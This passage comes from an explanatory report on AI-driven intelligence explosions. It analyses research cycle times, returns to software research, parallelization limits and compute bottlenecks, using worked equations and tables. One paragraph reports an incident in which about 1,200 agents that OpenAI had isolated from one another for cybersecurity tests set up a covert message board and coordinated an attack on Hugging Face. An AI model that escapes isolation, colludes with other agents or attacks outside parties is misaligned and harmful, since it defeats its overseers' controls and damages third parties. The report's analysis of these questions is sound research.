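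If the first training run takes two months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, all the runs together finish within 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they finish within eight. Eth and Davidson add that $r$ must stay above 1 while some of the efficiency gains go into faster training. They think retraining would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it, but they allow that shortening the runs might conflict with keeping $r$ above 1.

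### How long cycles last

In March 2025, Forethought estimated that a training run for a leading model took about three months and that frontier models were released one to two years apart. By these rough figures, the final training run took up only an eighth to a quarter of the gap between releases. If AI had made everything else instantaneous, the gap would have shrunk by a factor of four to eight, to the three months needed for training.

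How training time is changing is harder to establish than how long training takes. Eth and Davidson noted, also in early 2025, that fine-tuning after the main training run was still much shorter than the run itself but seemed to be getting longer and more important to capability. That would lengthen one part of the cycle while AI shortened others. But the length of a run is partly a commercial choice, and if progress were so fast that a new model became outdated within weeks, companies would have a strong reason to accept shorter runs.

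Releases can become more frequent without cycles getting shorter. For example, a company with three teams that each take 12 months to build a model can release one every four months if the teams start four months apart, but each cycle still takes 12 months. A model released in January can contribute to every step of the project that starts then, which finishes the following January. The January model can only help finish the models released in May and September, because work on them had already begun.

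The gap between releases can also be longer than the cycle. AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, so a model may already be helping to improve its successor by the time it is released. A company might also never release a model but still use it to build the next one. Version numbers don't reliably mark cycles either, since two releases may share the same main training run and differ only in fine-tuning.

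The relevant interval runs from the day a model starts doing research to the day the model it helped build replaces it. To measure it, outsiders would need to know when each training phase began and ended and when staff first used the new model. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report these times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

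Faster capability growth doesn't show that cycles are getting shorter, because doubling times can fall even if cycles stay the same length. If successive six-month cycles multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum cycle time that research cannot reduce. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop could shrink to zero, because each kind of improvement, from a new chip-printing machine to a scaffold change, seems to need some minimum time.

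The shortest loop, changing a model's scaffold, is unlikely to set the pace of growth because the gains from scaffold changes alone probably run out quickly. Suppose each new pretrained model allows scaffold changes that raise capability by 20% in total, and an AI finds them all within a day. Capability then stays flat until the next pretrained model arrives. Scaffold changes add to the gain from each pretrained model, but how often those gains come depends on how often new models arrive.

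By Ord's theorem, a floor on cycle length rules out a singularity. Once cycles reach that floor, capability grows linearly if each cycle adds the same amount, and exponentially, perhaps very steeply, if each adds the same percentage.

Ord considers the second case plausible and uses it to sketch four phases of an explosion. First, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. When cycle times approach their floor, growth becomes exponential again, but at the speed of machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some upper limit. A model that predicts a singularity could describe the second phase well and still be badly wrong about the third. Even within the second phase, the growth rate climbs more slowly as cycle times near their floor.

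In Ord's sequence, each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor until the limit is near. If gains shrink from the start, there is no third phase.

### Shrinking gains with a floor

In the earlier example, the company's gains start at 0.1 log units and shrink by 5% each cycle, while each cycle is 20% shorter than the last. With no minimum cycle length, its capability approaches 7.4 times its starting level within 30 months.

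Now suppose no cycle can take less than a month. The first nine cycles are unchanged, since the ninth lasts just over a month. The tenth would have taken about 24 days, but now it takes a month, as does every later cycle.

Monthly growth peaks in the ninth cycle at roughly 6.8%, about four times its starting rate of 1.7%. After that, nothing offsets the shrinking gains, and the growth rate falls by 5% every month. At month 30, capability is about 2.6 times its starting level instead of 7.4 times. By month 53, capability is growing no faster than at the start. After 45 cycles, or about 62 months, the company has made 90% of its total log gain, and capability is about six times its starting level.

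Growth here is explosive for about two years and then fades. If the gain had stayed at 0.1 per cycle, as in Ord's sequence, growth would have levelled off at six times its starting rate.

The height of the floor makes a large difference to the speed, though none to the limit.

| Shortest possible cycle | Peak growth per month, compared with the start | Time to 90% of the total log gain |
|---|---|---|
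| No floor | rises without limit | 30 months |
| A quarter of a month | 11 times | 36 months |
| One month | 4 times | 62 months |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 141 months |

In Forethought's 2025 figures, a training run takes about three months. If a company in this example could never make its cycles shorter than that, growth would peak in the fourth cycle at less than twice the original rate, and the company would need nearly twelve years to get most of the gain.

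If a cycle cannot take less than one month, the company could stay at its peak rate only if every later gain were as large as the ninth cycle's. By the 45th cycle, that gain would be about six times as large as the shrinking pattern provides, so each cycle would need more researchers or more computing than the one before it.

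## More AI researchers in each cycle

If doubling a research team raises its output by about 52%, the company in the example with a one-month floor would need roughly twenty times as many researchers by its 45th cycle to keep its gain per cycle from shrinking.

AI could supply part of that increase. Suppose capability in the example means algorithmic efficiency. If the company kept its gain steady from the ninth cycle to the 45th, efficiency would rise about 11-fold, so the same chips could run about 11 times as many AI researchers. That is about half as many as the company would need to keep its gain steady, so its gains would shrink. If gains on fixed inputs shrank by 3% a cycle instead of 5%, the company would need only about six times as many researchers, and its chips could run about 17 times as many, so its gains would grow.

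### The research equation with AI researchers

Jones's equation turns this comparison into a general condition. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

As before, $\lambda$ reflects crowding among the $L$ researchers, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the easy ideas run out.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing, $C$, and that $A$ is the number of AI researchers each unit of computing can run. The workforce is then $L = CA$, and putting this into the equation gives

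$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Raising efficiency adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, but also uses up easy ideas, which lowers it. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so that $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1, the first effect is stronger and growth accelerates. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, growth is exponential, and if $\lambda$ is smaller, growth fades.

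Each time efficiency doubles, the next doubling gets harder, and keeping progress steady takes $2^{1/r}$ times as many AI researchers. The doubling gives the company twice as many. If $r$ is 1.5, steady progress takes 59% more researchers, so progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.67, it takes 183% more, so progress slows down.

Ord uses $r$ for a different number, $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is the exponent on $A$ in the equation for $\dot{A}$ once AI does the research. Both versions are above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, but if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, for example, his $r$ is 1.2 and the one used here is 1.5.

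### A worked example

With those two values, each doubling of efficiency takes a human team of fixed size 32% longer than the last. If AI researchers do the work instead, and their number doubles whenever efficiency does, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last.

The shrinking doubling times add up to about 7.7 times the first, including the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the equation reaches infinity in just under four years, although by Ord's theorem any minimum cycle time would prevent that.

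Swapping the two values, so that $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.6, reverses the result. The AI workforce still doubles with every doubling of efficiency, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

| $\lambda$ and $\beta$ | Workforce | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Progress per researcher, after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | fixed | 32% longer | falls 24% |
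| 0.6 and 0.4 | grows with efficiency | 13% shorter | falls 43% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | fixed | 52% longer | falls 34% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | grows with efficiency | 15% longer | falls 56% |

The last column gives the growth rate of efficiency divided by the number of researchers, which is how Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity. It falls in every row, and it falls faster in the accelerating case than for the fixed human team with the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$, because researchers in a growing workforce increasingly crowd one another as well as using up ideas. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, and ruling one out requires showing that productivity falls too fast for the growing workforce to compensate.

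### Estimates of r from past research

Estimates of $r$ come from research done by humans, because no company has yet automated all of its research. If efficiency and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, $r$ is 1.5.

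Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted the Elo gains of successive versions between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing, which gave 255 data points. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project ran each day.

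Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an $r$ of 2.4. Fitting the full equation gave 0.83, about a third of that. The shortcut works only when both quantities are growing steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. At the fitted values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, 0.39 and 0.48, an automated Stockfish project would slow gradually, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last.

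For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years. For each field, they counted the people who had published on the subject, started with a deliberately vague guess about $r$ (a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37), and updated it using that field's average rate.

| Field | What improved | Doubling time | Period | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
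|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | computing needed to play at a given level | varied | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | computing needed for training | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | amount of experience needed for training | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | computing needed to solve a problem | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
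| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimization) | computing needed to solve a problem | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Apart from the figure for chess, the ranges cover 90% of the probability. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Because each field has only one data point, the estimates also depend a good deal on the method. For linear programming, the shortcut would give 1.5 instead of 1.1.

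The data from the two AI fields are also not quite what the equation needs. It needs runtime efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the same chips can run, but the vision data measure the computing needed for training and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, puts more weight on chess because the chess data are best, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion. But the research input for chess is the number of tests, which take computing to run, so the chess $\lambda$ may describe returns to experiments better than returns to researchers.

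The equation does worse on the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues refitted the US data that Bloom and colleagues used and got an $r$ of about 0.25, close to the original estimate of 0.32. However, they couldn't rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. When two quantities both grow exponentially, their history can be used to estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ but little else. The number of researchers and productivity had risen together so steadily that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately.

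### Later estimates

Eth and Davidson started from the vision estimate of 1.4 in 2025 and adjusted it by judgement. They thought fine-tuning, scaffolding and faster thinking could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, since these improvements multiply the effect of better training algorithms. They allowed perhaps another factor of two for AI that becomes more capable as well as cheaper. They also made a rough estimate of $r$ for algorithms in general. Efficiency had improved by a median of 28% a year while the US supply of programmers grew by about 7%, which gives an $r$ of about 4. From all this they arrived at a range of 1 to 4, which they halved to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

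That range covers very different outcomes. In an example that leaves out crowding, the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. With an $r$ of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With an $r$ of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. Their central estimate for language models was higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the three fields. The 90% ranges are 1.07 to 3.21, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so only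 the first lies wholly above 1.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different research input, a combination of OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that, in natural-log units, staff grew by 0.85 a year, computing by 1.3 and training efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing a weight of about two thirds, its estimated share of research spending, so the combined input grew by about 1.15 a year. The resulting $r$ is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. For language models alone, changing the research input therefore halves the central estimate and moves it from above 1 to below it.

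Both measures of research input are incomplete. Counting papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from computer vision, while counting one company's inputs leaves out the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the total research effort behind language models grew more slowly than OpenAI did, which would make the true $r$ higher than 0.96.

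### Why the past may be a poor guide

The main reason to adjust $r$ down is that past efficiency gains came while computing power was also growing quickly. Eth and Davidson point out that more chips allowed more and larger experiments. Each new scale of hardware may also have made a new set of easy ideas usable. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power and fairly small gains in those that use little. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might run through the remaining easy ideas much faster than the historical record suggests.

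The size of this correction is largely a guess, though Eth and Davidson mention one piece of evidence. OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image recognition system to the same level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, compared with every nine months in the vision data above. With the slower figure and the same growth in authors, $r$ for vision would be about 0.8. The periods and methods differ, so this shows little more than how sensitive the estimate is.

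A fixed supply of computing power for experiments may matter even more. Ho and Whitfill calculate that it could cut every estimate by a factor of three, to below 1.

Other considerations push $r$ up. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, but Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would expand the effective workforce by more than the equation allows. However, Ho and Whitfill suggest that intelligence itself may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring intelligence instead would give a lower $r$.

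For AI software, $r$ is probably within a factor of two or three of 1. That is much higher than the estimates for the economy as a whole, but far too uncertain to say whether a fully automated company would start above or below the threshold.

### A workforce of millions

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion driven by software is a real possibility and that governments should prepare for it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

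Their mechanism is the feedback loop in the equation, and they estimate the size of the workforce. By their estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, their range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies.

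This estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The company would have to use all of this computing for research and leave none for its customers. An AI system as good as an expert would also have to need no more computing to run than today's systems, and Eth and Davidson had warned that it might need far more. If a system needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computing each copy needs. Chan and colleagues expect that even today's pace of improvement would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

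They also calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The weak point is the $\lambda$ of 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as though researchers helped each other more as their numbers grew. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data can't determine $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, though they hope the ratio is reasonably accurate. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on both numbers. The next table varies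 $\lambda$ while keeping $r$ at 1.39, the ratio in the 17-month calculation.

| $\lambda$ | Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times faster | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 24% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 18% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 9% | 15-million-fold | 44 months |
| 0.2 | 4% | about $10^{18}$-fold | 9 years |

With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the loop would almost certainly reach the limits of efficiency long before progress became ten times faster. Growth would still be explosive in the broad sense, but the acceleration from one doubling to the next would be hard to notice.

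All four rows leave out any jump in speed at the moment of full automation. If a company went from thousands of researchers to millions, roughly a thousandfold increase, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 would make its progress 63 times as fast. An efficiency doubling that now takes 4.5 months would then take about two days. Eth and Davidson guess at a much smaller speedup, with the doubling time falling from about six months to a month or two. If crowding were the only reason a thousandfold increase in researchers sped progress up only three- to sixfold, $\lambda$ would be about 0.2, as in the last row of the table. Someone who expects a modest jump because researchers get in each other's way should therefore expect slow acceleration afterwards too.

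### Limits on working in parallel

The equation has no upper limit on how much a larger workforce can speed up research, so it implies that enough researchers could double efficiency in ten minutes. The economist Phil Trammell disputes the assumption that there is no limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but if two teams discover the same algorithm, the world gains only one algorithm. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

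AI researchers could duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Copies of one model share the same biases, so they are likely to try similar ideas and miss the same ones. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Copies also share the same level of ability. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay on the economics of AI, describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR in which finding improvements to an algorithm is like picking apples. An AI agent picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, and then its returns fall sharply. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of professional work. In this model, ten times as many agents would pick the low apples sooner, but only a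 better AI model could reach the higher ones. The gain in each cycle would then depend mostly on how much higher the new AI model could reach.

Some work also has to happen in order. Some computations in training must wait for earlier ones, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single one shorter. Researchers can't avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Even if each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions.

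The last difficulty is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and fit their work together. At any given time, the tools for this can handle only a limited number of researchers, and improving the tools is itself a research problem.

### Trammell's third parameter

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work productively at once. His examples include the agent teams that Anthropic has developed and, in a robot factory, a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to the production line at the same time. In his model, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. A simple version is

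$$E = \min(L, P)$$

where $E$ is effective input and $P$ is the largest number of researchers that current tools can use. He thinks $P$ has usually grown fast enough in the past for the shortage of researchers to matter more. If he is right, historical estimates of $r$ contain little information about $P$, because it was rarely the constraint.

Growth after automation then depends on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

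The exact boundaries depend on how a model defines its quantities. In the worked example, with a $\lambda$ of 0.6 and a $\beta$ of 0.4, the number of AI researchers doubles with every doubling of efficiency. Suppose the company's tools already limit how many of these researchers it can use. If the usable number rises by 80% with every doubling of efficiency, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, compared with 13% less without the limit. If it rises by 59%, each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If it rises by 40%, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last. If the tools never improve, each doubling takes 32% longer, as it does for the fixed human team.

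An $r$ below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs in Trammell's model, but an $r$ above 1 is no longer enough to produce one. Better estimates of $r$ therefore can't establish on their own that an explosion would happen.

A limit on how many researchers today's tools can coordinate also weakens an argument by Chan and colleagues, which suggests that the speed-up could be substantial. They say that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. The standard equation treats gaining and losing researchers symmetrically. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, a tenth of the researchers would make progress about four times slower, and ten times as many would make it about four times faster. If today's tools are already close to their limit, losing researchers would still slow progress, but adding them would help much less.

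Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still produce an explosion, and he grants AI teams several advantages over human ones. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. AI researchers can become more intelligent much faster than people can. They also presumably won't leave to found competitors, which some growth models suggest would speed up progress considerably. Shared biases might be temporary, because developers can modify neural networks far more easily than human brains and could eventually build teams more diverse than any human group.

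Most of these advantages raise the limit on the usable number of researchers without removing it. Raising it once makes progress faster from then on, but progress keeps accelerating only if the limit keeps rising with each doubling of efficiency. Intelligence is the exception, because progress can speed up with the same number of AI researchers if each new generation has better judgement about which experiments to run.

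There is some evidence that large groups of agents can organize themselves without human help. Chan and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each isolated from the others. The agents found a way to communicate over a makeshift message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the incident does not show how much more 1,200 agents achieved than 100 would have.

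Trammell proposes an experiment that could show how many AI agents can work on a problem before extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises. He wrote in July 2026 that hardly anyone had studied the question.

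Such an experiment has to tell crowding apart from a shortage of ideas, since 1,000 agents might do no better than 100 because the problem has few improvements left to find. One way is to compare 1,000 agents working for one day with 100 agents working for ten days. Both groups put in the same total effort, so if the smaller group gets further, the reason must be crowding or the need to do some work in sequence. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the smaller group should do about 2.5 times as much research.

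## More compute in each cycle

The research equation counts chips only as hardware for running AI researchers. An AI company also needs chips to run the researchers' experiments, and each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. More efficient algorithms let the company run more AI researchers, but they may not let it test more ideas. If the number of tests limits progress, adding researchers will eventually make little difference.

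Most of the computing that AI companies use for research already goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024, or 90% of its research computing budget, on trial runs, synthetic training data and basic research. It estimated the cost of the final runs on rented chips and compared this with press reports of OpenAI's total spending, so an error in either number would change the estimated share. Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern at other AI companies.

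Outsiders still don't know how much of this computing is used to run AI researchers, but the amount is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

### A hundred times the researchers, the same experiments

Suppose a company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its computing for experiments stays the same. The extra researchers might compensate by planning experiments better, testing ideas on smaller models and stopping failed runs early. Labour and experimental computing are substitutes if this works well, but complements if every idea needs its own large experiment and most of the new researchers have to wait for chips.

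Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use about $\sigma$% more computing per researcher. A standard formula for research effort $F$, with equal weights on experimental computing $E$ and labour $L$, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

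The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and experimental computing stays fixed.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 266 times | no limit |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 (weak complements) | 6 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |
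| 0 (perfect complements) | no change | no change | no change |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed experimental compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that once effort is near this ceiling, an explosion driven by software alone can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is the same as without experiments, so returns to software research ($r$) must be above 1.

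When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, each input has a fixed weight, and only labour's weight counts towards $r$. In the earlier example, with a $\lambda$ of 0.6 and a $\beta$ of 0.4, $r$ was 1.5 and progress accelerated. If labour has a weight of one half, $r$ falls to 0.75 and progress fades.

Estimates of the right weight differ widely. With the weight of about two thirds that Ho and Whitfill gave computing, based on spending data, $r$ in the example falls to 0.5 and progress fades. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing they would make progress 40% more slowly. A weight of two thirds would mean a slowdown of 78%. The researchers' guess implies a weight of only about 0.22, which raises $r$ to about 1.17, so progress in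 the example accelerates.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much the companies increased computing per employee as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

Their first version measures the total computing available for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing are strong substitutes. Their second version counts experiments near the scale of the leading models instead. These experiments need more computing as the models grow, so a company with ten times the chips may not be able to run any more of them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers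 would add nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts included operations staff, and some of their wage data came from job postings and salary websites. They also had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That ratio matches OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on "research compute amortization" and $3 billion on "compute to train models". However, Epoch AI finds it unclear what these categories mean, and its own 90% estimate suggests that research used more computing than training.

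If the true ratio had stayed constant, using the wrong value would have little effect on the estimates, because they depend on changes over time. But a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run never changed. The second version is therefore an attempt to measure how companies substitute between labour and an input that is assumed to be constant.

Estimates also come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson, quotes an Epoch AI argument based on US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that it would cap software progress at about six times today's pace.

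Davidson replies that such ceilings are implausibly low. The estimates he found for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at 2 to 100 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. He finds a cap below 10 times implausible because these researchers could shrink experiments, improve every part of the software and choose much better ideas to test. This is a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers. His stronger point is that the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones.

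He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of $\sigma$, and progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

This works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. Researchers may need tests close in size to the largest training run, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those that fit on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were essential, and it did not. This is good evidence against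 perfect complements. But larger training runs may have led to new ideas during that decade, so it doesn't show that progress would continue on fixed chips.

Davidson thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of computing power would not matter much until late in an explosion. In the table, however, the results for these two values already differ by a factor of three at 1,000 times the labour, which is roughly the jump from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%.

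The newest calibration, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is inconclusive. It models AI taking over a growing share of research tasks without ever doing all of them. For an explosion, AI researchers must become cheaper to run, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink, both quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the model's inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

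Tadepalli's elasticity measures how well more work on some research tasks makes up for less on others. The baseline is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but these values are assumptions taken mostly from models of economic growth. The model uses computing only to run AI researchers, so it does not account for a shortage of experiments, which would lower the 49%.

Ho and Whitfill concluded that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or using AI labour to make the trial cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

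### How growing compute hides shrinking returns

No AI company has had to work with a fixed stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. Leading companies have also increased their staff two- to threefold a year.

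In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which combines people and computing, both triple every year. Each tripling of efficiency then takes three times as much effort as the one before, and after three years it takes 27 times as much. If a cycle takes a year, the gain per cycle stays constant, so the diminishing returns can't be seen from the gains alone.

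Diminishing returns would slow progress once effort stopped growing. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both 0.4 and AI gave no help, the pace would fall from threefold a year to about 1.6-fold a year within three years.

Moving chips from one job to another can also hide shrinking returns for a while. If OpenAI's researchers kept doubling their use of coding agents every month, that use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. No company's stock of chips grows nearly that fast, so most of the increase would have to come from chips now used for other work. An activity that uses 1% of a company's chips would use all of them before its seventh doubling.

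### The steady growth rate

When AI systems contribute to AI research, some of the growth in research effort comes from them and some comes from outside. The derivation below starts from a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who give a condition under which growth keeps accelerating on its own. Their model also implies how fast efficiency grows when the feedback is too weak to meet that condition.

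Four quantities are needed:

- $\rho$ is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- $h$ is the growth rate of research effort from outside inputs, such as people and experimental computing.
- $g$ is the growth rate of training compute.
- $k$ is the feedback strength.

In the model, better algorithms and more training compute raise capability in the same way, because capability depends only on their product. If efficiency grows at the rate $g_A$, this product grows at $g_A + g$. More capable AI researchers then add to research effort, and the feedback strength $k$ measures how much of this growth returns as growth in efficiency. Adding the part that comes from outside effort gives

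$$g_A = \rho h + k\,(g_A + g)$$

Moving the terms with $g_A$ to one side gives the steady growth rate:

$$g_A = \frac{\rho h + k g}{1-k}$$

This holds if $k$ is constant and below 1. The table assumes that $\rho$ is 1 and that outside research effort doubles every year.

| Feedback strength $k$ | Factor $1/(1-k)$ | Efficiency doublings per year, training compute fixed | Efficiency doublings per year, training compute also doubling |
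|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

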